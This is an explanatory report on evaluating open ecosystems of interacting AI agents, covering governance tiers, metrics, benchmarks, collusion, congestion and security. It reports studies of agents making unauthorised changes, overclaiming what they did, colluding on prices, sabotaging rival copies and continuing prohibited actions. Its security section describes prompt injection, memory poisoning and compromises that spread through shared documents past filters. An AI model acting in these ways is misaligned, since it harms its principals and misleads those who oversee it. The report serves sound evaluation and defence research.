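# Evaluating open ecosystems of interacting AI agents: security, economic and governance measures

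## What is an open ecosystem of AI agents, and what can be evaluated in it?

An open ecosystem of AI agents is a setting where software agents acting for different people and organisations interact, can join or leave, and are under no common authority. The agents may buy and sell, use one another's services, or just depend on the same tools and records. Evaluating such an ecosystem means testing or observing it to find out how secure it is for participants, whether its interactions are worth what they cost, and who is responsible when they go wrong.

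*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an internet on which people remain the end users but agents do the navigating. For example, a traveller gives a destination, a date and a budget, and an agent compares the flights and books one. Evaluators are used to testing one AI system on a list of tasks, though that is far from a solved problem. They no longer control the test when its results depend on agents that other people built and can change overnight.

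### One purchase, two agents

A small purchase can introduce the vocabulary. A buyer wants a used camera and will pay up to €300. She gives the job to a shopping agent, which searches a public registry, finds an agent operated by a camera shop, asks about condition and delivery, bargains over the price and pays.

An *agent* here is a language model inside a software loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool such as a search or a payment, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, so the buyer is one principal and the shop another. An agent's *counterparty* is the agent on the other side of the deal, or the person behind it. The registry, the message format and the payment service are *shared infrastructure*, which many agents rely on and neither the buyer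 nor the shop owns. The *population* is the mix of agents present at a given time, including the agents of every other shopper and shop, and perhaps those of one operator posing as fifty. Verbs such as "plan" and "bargain" describe the software's output and do not imply human-like intent.

### Who governs the setting

How much of this purchase an evaluator can inspect depends on who sets the rules. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gives the clearest account of this in an August 2026 report for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

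Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. The camera purchase would be an example if a retail chain's stock-buying agent ordered from the same chain's warehouse agent. An evaluator inside the chain can read both agents' instructions and logs. They can also run the whole system in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), set up as it will later be used, and deliberately corrupt a message to see whether the error spreads. The evaluator still needs many runs to get statistically meaningful results, because the number of possible states multiplies with the number of agents and two runs from an identical start can end differently.

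*Federated governance* covers several organisations that deploy agents under agreed rules, which the participants may write together or a mediating party may set. One example is a marketplace whose terms both the buyer and the shop have accepted. The buyer's evaluator can see the buyer's agent and the messages it exchanges with the shop, but not the shop's model, instructions or internal records. The marketplace can partly make up for this by requiring joint tests in a shared sandbox. Otherwise, the evaluator has to build stand-ins for the shops' agents, and the quality of her results depends on how accurately she guesses their design. The marketplace operator can watch prices across all sellers, impose a message format, delay transactions or suspend an agent, but it cannot look inside the participants' agents unless the rules require disclosure.

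*Open environments* have no central authority. The buyer's agent meets the shop's agent through a public registry, and her evaluator may not know who is behind the shop's agent, or even whether it is an AI agent. She controls little beyond her own agent and the tools it can reach. Participants can adopt voluntary standards for identity or reputation, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, but nobody can compel others to join. No operator can observe the whole population, and even counting the participants is difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

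Reid and colleagues treat entry into a tier as a choice an organisation makes when it deploys an agent, but their own cases suggest that it can also happen by accident. For example, a company builds a customer-service agent for human customers, and a customer connects his own agent, which the company does not govern. Or a seller's agent sends a link, the buyer's agent follows it, and the negotiation continues outside the marketplace and its rules. An evaluator should therefore check which tier an interaction is in, and check again after launch.

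### One agent, one interaction, the whole population

The tiers concern access. A separate choice is what to evaluate, and there are three candidates.

The first is a single agent. For the shopping agent one might ask: how often does it spend more than its principal allows?

The second is an interaction. Here an evaluation can check whether the two agents agreed to the same terms when they closed the deal. Reid and colleagues give the example of a data field labelled "deadline" that means something different to each agent. If the shop's agent reads it as the dispatch date and the buyer's agent reads it as the arrival date, each acts correctly on its own reading, but the camera still arrives late. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the fault.

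The third is the population. An evaluation at this level can test whether thousands of shopping agents switch together to a shop that cuts its price, and how prices then change. Reid and colleagues sketch one possible outcome in a market with a few large sellers. The surge in demand leads the cheapest seller to raise its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest, that seller raises its price too, and the market cycles, even though every agent is doing its job of finding the lowest price.

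Good results at one level do not carry over to the next, partly because agents share models. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from models on public leaderboards, not from trading agents, but shared errors would matter in a market too. If 2% of all purchases go wrong, the errors might be scattered across unrelated buyers, or one product description might mislead most of the agents on the same afternoon. The average error rate is the same, but the second case is far worse for the market. Good results for the market as a whole do not guarantee good results for each buyer either, since prices can look orderly overall while one buyer's agent overpays every time.

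### From a broad property to a number

"Security" and "accountability" are *dimensions*, broad properties that cannot be counted directly. A *metric* is a defined quantity that represents part of a dimension, and it needs a unit, a denominator and a procedure. For the shopping agent, one metric of proper authorisation would be the number of purchases above the principal's limit per 1,000 completed purchases, taken from payment records.

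Whether a purchase counts as overspending can depend on which spending limit the evaluator uses. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation of several days, its principal notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. This is a violation if the evaluator uses the limit at the time of payment, but not if the evaluator uses the limit at the start of the negotiation. The denominator matters as much. Five overspends per 1,000 purchases is a different finding from five per 1,000 negotiations, most of which may have ended without a sale.

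A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with fixed conditions and a scoring rule, so that different agents face the same test. Its worth depends on its *validity*, which Reid and colleagues define as the degree to which a result predicts behaviour in deployment. For example, a bargaining benchmark might use a scripted seller that accepts any offer above 80% of the asking price. Its scores would be easy to obtain and repeatable, but they would mostly reflect how quickly an agent finds the threshold. They might predict very little about how the agent would perform against a shop's agent that bluffs, waits or walks away. The field is currently close to this situation, because multi-agent benchmarks rely on simplified simulations, and Reid and colleagues judge the gap between what developers evaluate beforehand and what happens in deployment to be wide.

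### Can it, and will it?

An evaluation can measure an agent's *capability*, which is whether it can do something, and its *propensity*, which is whether it will do it under given conditions.

Take the invention of a rival offer. To test capability, an evaluator instructs the shopping agent to bluff and checks whether the bluff is coherent and convincing. To test propensity, she gives it an ordinary instruction, such as getting a good price, runs several hundred negotiations, and counts how many contain an offer that never existed. An agent may be an excellent liar on request and almost never lie unprompted. It may also lie rarely with patient sellers and often with stubborn ones, so a propensity figure without its conditions is incomplete. (Reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials, is a further property, and a high score from a single attempt per task does not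 establish it.)

An organisation that runs every agent can reproduce the conditions its agents will meet, so it can estimate propensity reasonably well. In a federated setting, it has to use simulated counterparties or joint tests. In an open environment, the conditions are unbounded and keep changing. Reid and colleagues conclude that the less evaluators know about these conditions, the more they must fall back on evaluating capability.

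That advice is sound, but it has a weakness that the same authors identify elsewhere. One example proves that an agent has a capability, but no number of failed attempts to elicit it proves that the capability is absent, especially when the agent has a reason to hide it. The buyer's evaluator therefore cannot certify that the shop's agent is unable to deceive. She can instead assume that it is able, test her own agent against a capable adversary, and measure the damage. She is then asking what the buyer's agent can withstand instead of what the counterparty is like, and in open environments usually only the first question can be answered.

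### What exists in late 2026

Most parts of the camera purchase now have working infrastructure behind them, though in unequal states of use.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the main standard for connecting agents to tools. It lets an agent query a database or operate an outside service through a common interface. SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026), which covers the update of 28 July 2026, reports that the AI developer Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. MCP is clearly in use. Jones, in *MCP is Growing Up*, puts monthly downloads of its developer kits at 97 million in March 2026 and the growth of its public server registry at 7.8-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. These are the foundation's own figures, and they count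 software downloads and registry entries, not agents or transactions. Coding agents also build a growing share of the tools.

Agents can exchange messages through A2A (Agent-to-Agent), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025 and then handed to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its capabilities, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A signature lets the shopping agent check who issued the card, but it isn't evidence of how the shop's agent will behave. A2A also excludes, by design, what a vendor's agent does inside its own process, so it standardises only the part of the interaction that evaluators could already see.

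It is harder to tell how widely organisations use A2A. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and production deployments in several industries. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in the middle of the year, found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. Most ran internal assistants whose output a person could check, or narrow customer-facing agents under strict guardrails. These accounts can both be true, because an organisation can support a standard without using it for much of its business. But the Linux Foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in its adoption, so the Australian consultations by Reid and colleagues, though small, are the better guide to ordinary practice.

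AI agents already make payments, but on a small scale. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026. Customers of two banks can authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made it. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, the company said on a later earnings call that agent transactions were rising weekly but were not yet significant in number. Visa (2026) announced on 17 November that more than 140 participants, including merchants and payment processors, were joining a programme to test such payments, with others to follow during 2027. In India, the payments company Cashfree set 6 November as the start date for a checkout that agents can operate, although the customer still approves each payment, according to CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent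 Payments Go Live*. The agent's role in a payment can therefore differ between systems, and an evaluator has to know which role she is measuring.

Several other standards have only been announced. Meta, the software company Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing one for personal agents that deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in late November that rival AI companies were working on common protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that merchants should not wait for a single standard to win, because probably none will.

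Registries and identity are the least mature part of the ecosystem. Public directories of agents exist, and agents in the AI Village, a long-running experiment, have entered themselves in two. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that would attach reputation signals to each entry. According to Reid and colleagues, as of August 2026 there was still no widely trusted issuer of agent identities, and no deployed reputation system could resist an operator who creates new identities at will.

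AI agents do not yet trade much with each other. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates, but their counterparties are still entirely or mostly human. Industry has deployed agents in open environments only at small scale.

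## Why is task success not enough?

Evaluators rely mostly on benchmarks because there is so little real trade between agents to observe. These benchmarks usually measure *task success*, the share of assigned tasks that an agent completes by the test's own criterion. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, notes that most public leaderboards still rank agents by a single outcome score.

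Task success is worth measuring, since a shopping agent that cannot buy a camera is no use to its principal. But an agent can complete its task while harming someone uninvolved, and several agents can each complete their tasks yet together produce a poor result. Some properties of an ecosystem, such as how crowded a service is or how much the agents' choices vary, are also not part of any agent's task. Evidence for one of these three claims does not establish the others.

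### Harm outside the task

A user asks an office assistant to reply to a customer's email about an outage. The assistant replies, but it also comments on an internal ticket about the outage, which the user did not ask it to do. A test that checks only for the reply counts this as a success.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unauthorised changes while completing a task. Its benchmark has 201 tasks with email, calendar and ticket tools, and each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions, checks whether the goal was met at the end, and flags every change outside the list. Eleven models attempted each task once. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs contained an unauthorised change. In 7.6% of all runs, an unauthorised change reached someone outside the workspace,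 for example as an email.

The 12.8% figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should ask a question before acting. The benchmark sets no goal for these tasks, so every run counts as successful. On the other 156 tasks, the figure is 4.1%. The benchmark also counts breaches of permission without measuring the damage they cause, so a stray comment counts as much as a confidential email sent to a stranger. Even so, it shows differences between models that task success does not. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal almost equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs, respectively. Governance scores can also differ when task success is equal.

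People outside the task can also interfere with it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added four everyday hazards to tasks in simulated apps: an acquaintance asks the agent to change what the user wanted, a record contains an instruction to do something else, a message invites the agent to make changes in an app the task does not need, and a tool fails without reporting whether the action went through. With all four present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. A second grader checked for problems that the pass rate leaves out. By its count, the share of runs in which the agent claimed more than it had done rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. Because the hazards were added deliberately, these figures show how fragile the agents are, not how often they fail in use.

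### Agents that succeed alone and fail together

In the office tasks, one agent did something it should not have done, but a market can produce a bad result for one side even when no agent breaks a rule. Suppose four sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit, and 100 buyers each want one unit and value it at 20. Each seller's agent has to sell at a profit, and each buyer's agent has to get a unit for 20 or less. A party's *surplus* from a trade is the value of what it gets minus the value of what it gives up, so at a price of 11 a buyer's surplus is 9 and a seller's is 1 per unit.

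| | Price 11 | Price 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Buyers' surplus | 900 | 200 |
| Sellers' surplus | 100 | 800 |
| Total surplus | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sellers' share | 10% | 80% |

An evaluator cannot tell the two markets apart by task success or total surplus, and has to look at how buyers and sellers divide the surplus. No measurement can determine whether 80% is too much for the sellers, but buyers who delegated their shopping would presumably want to know the split.

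Total surplus stays constant here only because every buyer values the product at 20. If half of them valued it at 15, total surplus would be 750 at a price of 11 but only 500 at a price of 18, because 50 buyers would drop out. Their agents would be right to refuse, so an evaluator who counts correct refusals as successes would still report 100%, even though a third of the possible surplus was lost. If the evaluator counted those refusals as failures instead, the score would fall, but the buyers' agents would be blamed for a loss caused by the sellers' price.

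Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports experiments run mostly on copies of the company's own Claude models, includes a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Matching alone does not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices under fierce competition. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above cost the prices were, which Anthropic does not report.

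Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, does report levels. He ran markets of four sellers that could not communicate for 200 rounds each, and scored their profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what they would earn by setting prices jointly as a monopoly. On this scale, the constructed market above would score 0.1 at a price of 11 and 0.8 at a price of 18. Markets of four Claude sellers reached 0.79, Gemini sellers 0.72 and DeepSeek sellers 0.24. GPT sellers gained nothing, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Each model was the cheapest its developer offers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that such agents can hold prices up even when the goods are identical and the cheapest seller takes every buyer, conditions close to those in the constructed market.

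The evidence is mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers but only 3% above it with five, and they also fell when the sellers had unequal information. No one can predict a market's prices from a test of one seller's agent, because those prices depend on the number of sellers, the models they use and the information each has.

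Agents can fail as a group even when their interests do not conflict. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a common decision, such as which of two candidates to hire, and had them discuss it and vote. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were divided among them. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5, the best performer, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so most groups failed at a problem their models could solve.

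In another experiment, the weakness was too much trust. A listening agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted informants. The reports overlapped, so a careful listener could catch a contradiction. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and the listener's instructions did not hint that a source might be unreliable. When the lying rate was raised, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes held near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models, smaller members of the Claude family, fell to about 62%. A test with honest informants would not have revealed this difference. Anthropic points out that making agents more or less trusting in general would not fix both problems, because the groups with scattered facts gave too little weight to a single informed member, while the listeners gave too much to a single liar.

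A task score can even favour the worse outcome. Anthropic set three copies of one model to convert the same Python program into another language, but gave each copy a different target language and did not mention the other copies. Each model went through 120 episodes of up to four hours. Copies of every model tested soon treated the others as hostile and damaged their work. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but in most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out or the conflict was unresolved when time ran out.

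At most one of the three agents can complete its task here. If one agent wins by force, the group's task success is one in three, but it is zero if all three stop, clean up and ask a person to decide. Any owner of the program would prefer the second outcome. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents reached a truce by holding a performance contest, and the losers gave up their own instructions, which their principals might not have accepted.

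Interaction can also help. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as much computation and searched parts of the code that the separate agents were told to skip. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computation. But they had only 12 flaws in common, so each method found flaws that the other missed, which the totals don't show.

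### Properties that appear in nobody's task

Congestion is the simplest case. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no means to coordinate. They soon flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second, to get their own jobs through. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted with less traffic, so this ratio does not measure how much work was lost. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem as each agent asking for the amount that suits it when the requests together exceed the capacity of the shared resource. An agent that sends 30 requests per second would probably do well if tested alone.

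The traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows the harm more clearly. Each day, 50 copies of a small GPT model chose between two identical roads. If *n* of *N* commuters take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. When a daily tip named the less crowded road, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would follow the tip. About 96% of the agents then took the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 to 26 minutes by switching, but few did.

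Every agent arrived every day, so a test of arrivals would have recorded complete success. The average travel time is informative, but it doesn't show who waits. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road. The group averaged 71 minutes, but the people averaged 44 and the agents 80. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku and 5 for Gemini. Similar agents can also make the opposite error. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes populations that left part of a service unused although every agent had correct information about it.

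Diversity is even further removed from any one agent's task, because only a group can be diverse. Anthropic's experiments include several cases where the agents lacked diversity. Of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two parties do best over time if both cooperate, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined everyone's score.

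Correlated errors matter more as the number of agents grows. If 100 agents estimate a price and make independent errors of typical size *s*, the typical error of their average is *s*/10. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average is about *s*/2, and adding agents never brings it below that. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives the corresponding result for systems with feedback, such as financial markets.

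These results may come from using copies of one model, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, partly because they "won't all be Claudes". But using models from different developers may not be enough. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied small teams in which one agent writes code and four others review it. Over five rounds, the teams cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. Yet some types of flaw became more common in the code that the reviewers approved. Many of the same types recurred across models, and teams of mixed models had the same problem. An average would show an improvement even though an attacker who knew one of these flaws could exploit it in many unrelated programs. These teams worked under one coordinator, so the result applies to an open ecosystem only by analogy. But Lee's markets were made up of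 competitors, and mixing models did not by itself lower prices there either. Only markets with four different models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that diversity among models increases the risk of overload when resources are scarce. An evaluator who reports a diversity score therefore has to state what the agents were competing for.

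### What a benchmark for a web of agents scores

Benchmark designers have begun to include several agents with separate roles. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) tests agents on the kind of internet that Yang and colleagues describe. It has 100 websites with 18.4 million documents. Each site has its own *content agent*, the only agent that can search it. A *user agent* receives a request, decides which content agents to ask, and assembles an answer. The tasks are 354 web searches, 281 recommendations based on browsing history, 53 factual questions and 331 research reports. The scores measure how well the user agent ranks relevant documents, whether its answers are correct, and how complete, consistent, clear and insightful its reports are.

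All of these are forms of task success for the user agent's principal. With Gemini 3 Flash, searches through content agents returned the relevant document among the first three results 52% of the time, compared with 60% when the same model could search all sites through one central index. On factual questions, the model did better through content agents, answering 68% correctly compared with 60% through the index, but that is a difference of four questions out of 53.

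Zhong and colleagues also examined which sites get the traffic, separately from the scores. In the research task, Gemini's reports cited an average of four sources when it used content agents and eight when it used the central index, and about a quarter of all citations went to Wikipedia. They interpreted this as a gain in reliability and a loss for smaller sites. That loss matters to the sites' owners, but two user agents with equally good reports would get the same score even if one only ever sent readers to ten large sites.

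AgentWebBench leaves out most of what makes an ecosystem open. Nobody pays, no content agent has a reason to lie, and no action needs authorisation. Each request involves one user agent, so users do not compete for a service. The sites and their documents, collected in 2022, stay fixed, and no agents enter, leave or adapt. These choices keep the test repeatable, but other designs differ. Magentic Marketplace, for example, is a simulated economy that includes payment. A high score on AgentWebBench is evidence that an agent can find information through other agents, but not evidence about fraud, prices or congestion.

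### Could a better task definition include all of this?

A defender of task success can answer that the tasks were badly written. If the user did not want a comment on the ticket, the task should have ruled it out, and a run that added one would then count as a failure.

For known constraints this answer is right, and evaluators already act on it. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, counts a run as successful only if the agent reaches every goal and violates no safety constraint on the way. *SkillHarness* (2026) uses a measure called completion under policy:

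$$\text{CUP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \times P_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *C* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and *P* is 1 if it keeps to the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent scores zero if it refuses every task or if it completes every task by breaking the policy. The same idea lowers the average score on the office tasks from 89.2% to 77.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 drops to 67.7% and GPT-5.4 to 81.6%, so the gap between them grows from half a point to 14 points. This approach works because someone could write down in advance which changes the user permits. It also suits spending limits, privacy rules and lists of forbidden counterparties, which can be written down in advance too.

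Prices are harder to control through task rules. A task can forbid sellers' agents to make agreements, which would cover the private channel in Anthropic's game but not the public board, where each agent only read public prices and then set its own. A price of 18 does buyers little harm if the other three sellers charge 11, but a great deal if they all charge 18. A rule about one agent's conduct can capture that difference only if it refers to what the others do. A price cap would work in the constructed market, where costs and values are known, but evaluators of real markets rarely know either. Instructions may also fail to change behaviour. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the sellers' prompts did not reduce collusion, while external enforcement did.

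Agents can fail to serve the common good even when it is part of every agent's task. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources* recounts an earlier experiment by the same team that set roughly such a task, with a collective loss to avoid and a target for how many agents should take part. Agents that shared an identifier all made the same choice. When each received a private random number instead, the group's losses came close to what independent choices would produce. The agents already had the right goal but lacked something to make them act differently from one another, which only whoever sets up the whole population can supply.

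Group measures can also mislead when they are used as proxies for the property that matters. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a computer game together and tracked what share of their contributions entered the shared code. The share was far higher for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview than for older models, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share with real work on shared files, and the games were poor in every case.

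The remaining option is to define a task for the whole ecosystem, such as "keep the sellers' share below half" or "reject no more than one request in ten". Someone then has to choose the target and be able to act on it. That is possible under singular governance and, within the agreed rules, under federated governance. In an open environment nobody can do this, so nobody's task can include the congestion of a public registry or the similarity of all shopping agents. An evaluator can still measure these things, but only across the population, not by adding up the agents' individual scores.

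## How can security be measured when any participant may be hostile?

The content agents in AgentWebBench have no reason to give false information, but the shopping agent in the camera purchase may deal with participants that do. The seller may be a fraud, a product description may contain instructions meant for agents, and one operator may have written all of a shop's ratings.

Product descriptions can do harm because a language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. An agent that reads a web page may therefore follow an instruction that a stranger put there, which researchers call *prompt injection*. An agent is *compromised* once it acts on an attacker's instructions. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) point out in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that the damage can spread to other agents, because they use the compromised agent's summaries and carry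 out tasks it delegates. An evaluator therefore has to measure how well one agent resists attack, how easily a compromise passes between two agents, and how far it spreads through the population.

### One agent under attack

The usual metric for a single agent is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose a fraudster puts hostile text in 1,000 product descriptions, a shopping agent opens 400 of them, and it overpays in 20 cases. The success rate is 2% if every attack placed is counted, but 5% if only those the agent read are counted. The 5% measures how easily the agent is fooled by attacks it reads, while the 2% also depends on which products the search tool showed the agent.

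Success needs an equally strict definition. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if a log outside the agent's reach records that the prohibited action took place. It leaves runs that failed for technical reasons out of the denominator, because counting them as safe would make the agent look safer than it was. Even so, an attack success rate of 20% does not mean that the agent behaved safely in the other 80% of runs, because some of those are timeouts or failed attempts to carry out the harmful action.

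An agent that refuses every purchase has an attack success rate of zero. So an evaluator also needs to measure *useful work under attack*, the share of assigned legitimate tasks that the agent completes within its principal's limits while attacks are present. Legitimate tasks that the agent refuses count as incomplete.

For example, two shopping agents each complete 90 of 100 purchases when nobody attacks. Under attack, the cautious agent completes 45 and loses nothing to fraud. The bold agent completes 85 but sends three payments of €300 to a fraudster. If a missed purchase costs the principal €5 in wasted time, the attack costs the cautious agent's principal €225 and the bold agent's principal €925. With a spending limit of €50 per unknown seller, the bold agent's losses would fall to €175 and it would be the better choice. The attack success rate would be the same with or without the limit,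 so it cannot settle which agent to use. (Defences can also make agents worse at cooperating, which this example leaves out.)

Some attacks do no visible damage during the test. For example, an attacker may plant an instruction in an agent's memory that has no effect until a later task. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting process signals, such as broken constraints and gaps in the record of actions, alongside the attack success rate. For memory, this means inspecting what the agent has stored after the attack as well as what it did.

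### From one agent to the next

The metric for a link between agents is the *chance of transmission*, which is the number of newly compromised agents divided by the number of contacts between a compromised agent and a clean one. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a contact.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures transmission between assistants that never exchange messages. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and private groups of 3 to 12 people, in which each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants were connected only through documents that people shared and asked them to read or write. One document contained an attack, which the researchers followed from document to memory to new document. The attacker also ran an outside service that helped keep the attack intact.

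The researchers split transmission into two steps, exposure and adoption. The chance that a clean assistant's next document carried the attack was between 18% and 55%, depending on the model. The chance that an assistant adopted the attacker's goal after reading such a document was 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% for Kimi K2.6, 94% for GPT-OSS-120B and 100% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If 20% of the documents an assistant reads carry the attack, and it adopts the goal after reading 70% of those, transmission is 14% per document read but 70% per infected document read. A report that gives only one of these figures without its denominator could make the same assistant look fairly safe or nearly defenceless.

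The split also shows that assistants usually adopted the attack but often failed to copy it into the documents they wrote afterwards. Some kept the attacker's goal but lost the instruction to pass it on. In the DeepSeek simulations, 98% of assistants acquired the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instruction to spread it.

An agent can also spread a compromise without doing the harm itself. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested attacks on isolated copies of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, in 2,250 trials with five models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 63% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish. A filter could stop the harmful action while the compromise stayed in the agent's files and spread to other agents, which made the filtered agent an "asymptomatic carrier". Its attack success rate would be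 zero if only harmful actions were counted, although it might be the most dangerous agent in the population.

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents that rarely start a harmful action will continue one that began elsewhere. They built 20 scenarios and ran each once per condition with four model set-ups. The agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of runs on ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% of runs when told to continue half-finished work that was heading towards it. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when the researchers asked for the action directly. Evaluators who test only direct requests will therefore underestimate how often agents take prohibited actions after a bad handover. The half-finished work came from a model with weakened safeguards, and the researchers did not test whether the agents would pass it on, so these figures do not give the full probability of harmful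 behaviour spreading between agents.

### When a compromise spreads

Whether a compromise grows in a population depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises in turn. Epidemiologists call the average the *reproduction number*, *R*. Suppose a compromised agent contacts 5 clean agents per hour, each contact has a 0.1 chance of transmission, and an operator isolates the agent after 4 hours. It compromises 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 agents per hour, and so 2 in total:

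$$R = \text{contacts per hour} \times \text{chance of transmission} \times \text{hours active} = 5 \times 0.1 \times 4 = 2$$

If a compromised agent contacts five others per hour, each contact has a 10% chance of transmitting the compromise, and the operator isolates the agent after 4 hours, then each case leads to an average of two more. This average is the reproduction number, *R*. Starting from one case, the fifth generation has an average of 32 new cases. If the operator isolates compromised agents after 1.5 hours, *R* falls to 0.75, and the spread dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 cases, including the first. A test of the agents would give the same 10% per contact both times, because only the operator's speed has changed. In this example, *R* is below 1 when isolation takes less than 2 hours. If isolation still took 4 hours, the operator could bring *R* below 1 by limiting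 agents to fewer than 2.5 contacts per hour or by reducing the chance of transmission to below 5%.

A compromise with an *R* of 2 can still die out. If the number of new cases per agent varies only by chance (following a Poisson distribution), about one introduction in five does. An evaluator therefore learns little from releasing a compromise once in a test environment and seeing it disappear.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

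- Every contact is with a clean agent. This is nearly true at the start in a large population, but later many contacts are with agents already compromised.
- The three quantities are independent. If the busiest agents also take longest to isolate, multiplying the averages gives too low a number.
- Isolation is final, and the agent leaves nothing infectious behind.
- All agents are equally susceptible.

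Wu and colleagues drop the assumption that all agents are equally susceptible. They use a matrix that records how many agents of each type are compromised by one compromised agent of each type. Suppose there are two types, and each compromised agent compromises, on average, 0.5 agents of its own type and 1 of the other. *R* for the population is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, here 1.5, so the compromise spreads. An evaluator who traced transmission only between agents of the same type would report 0.5 and expect the compromise to die out.

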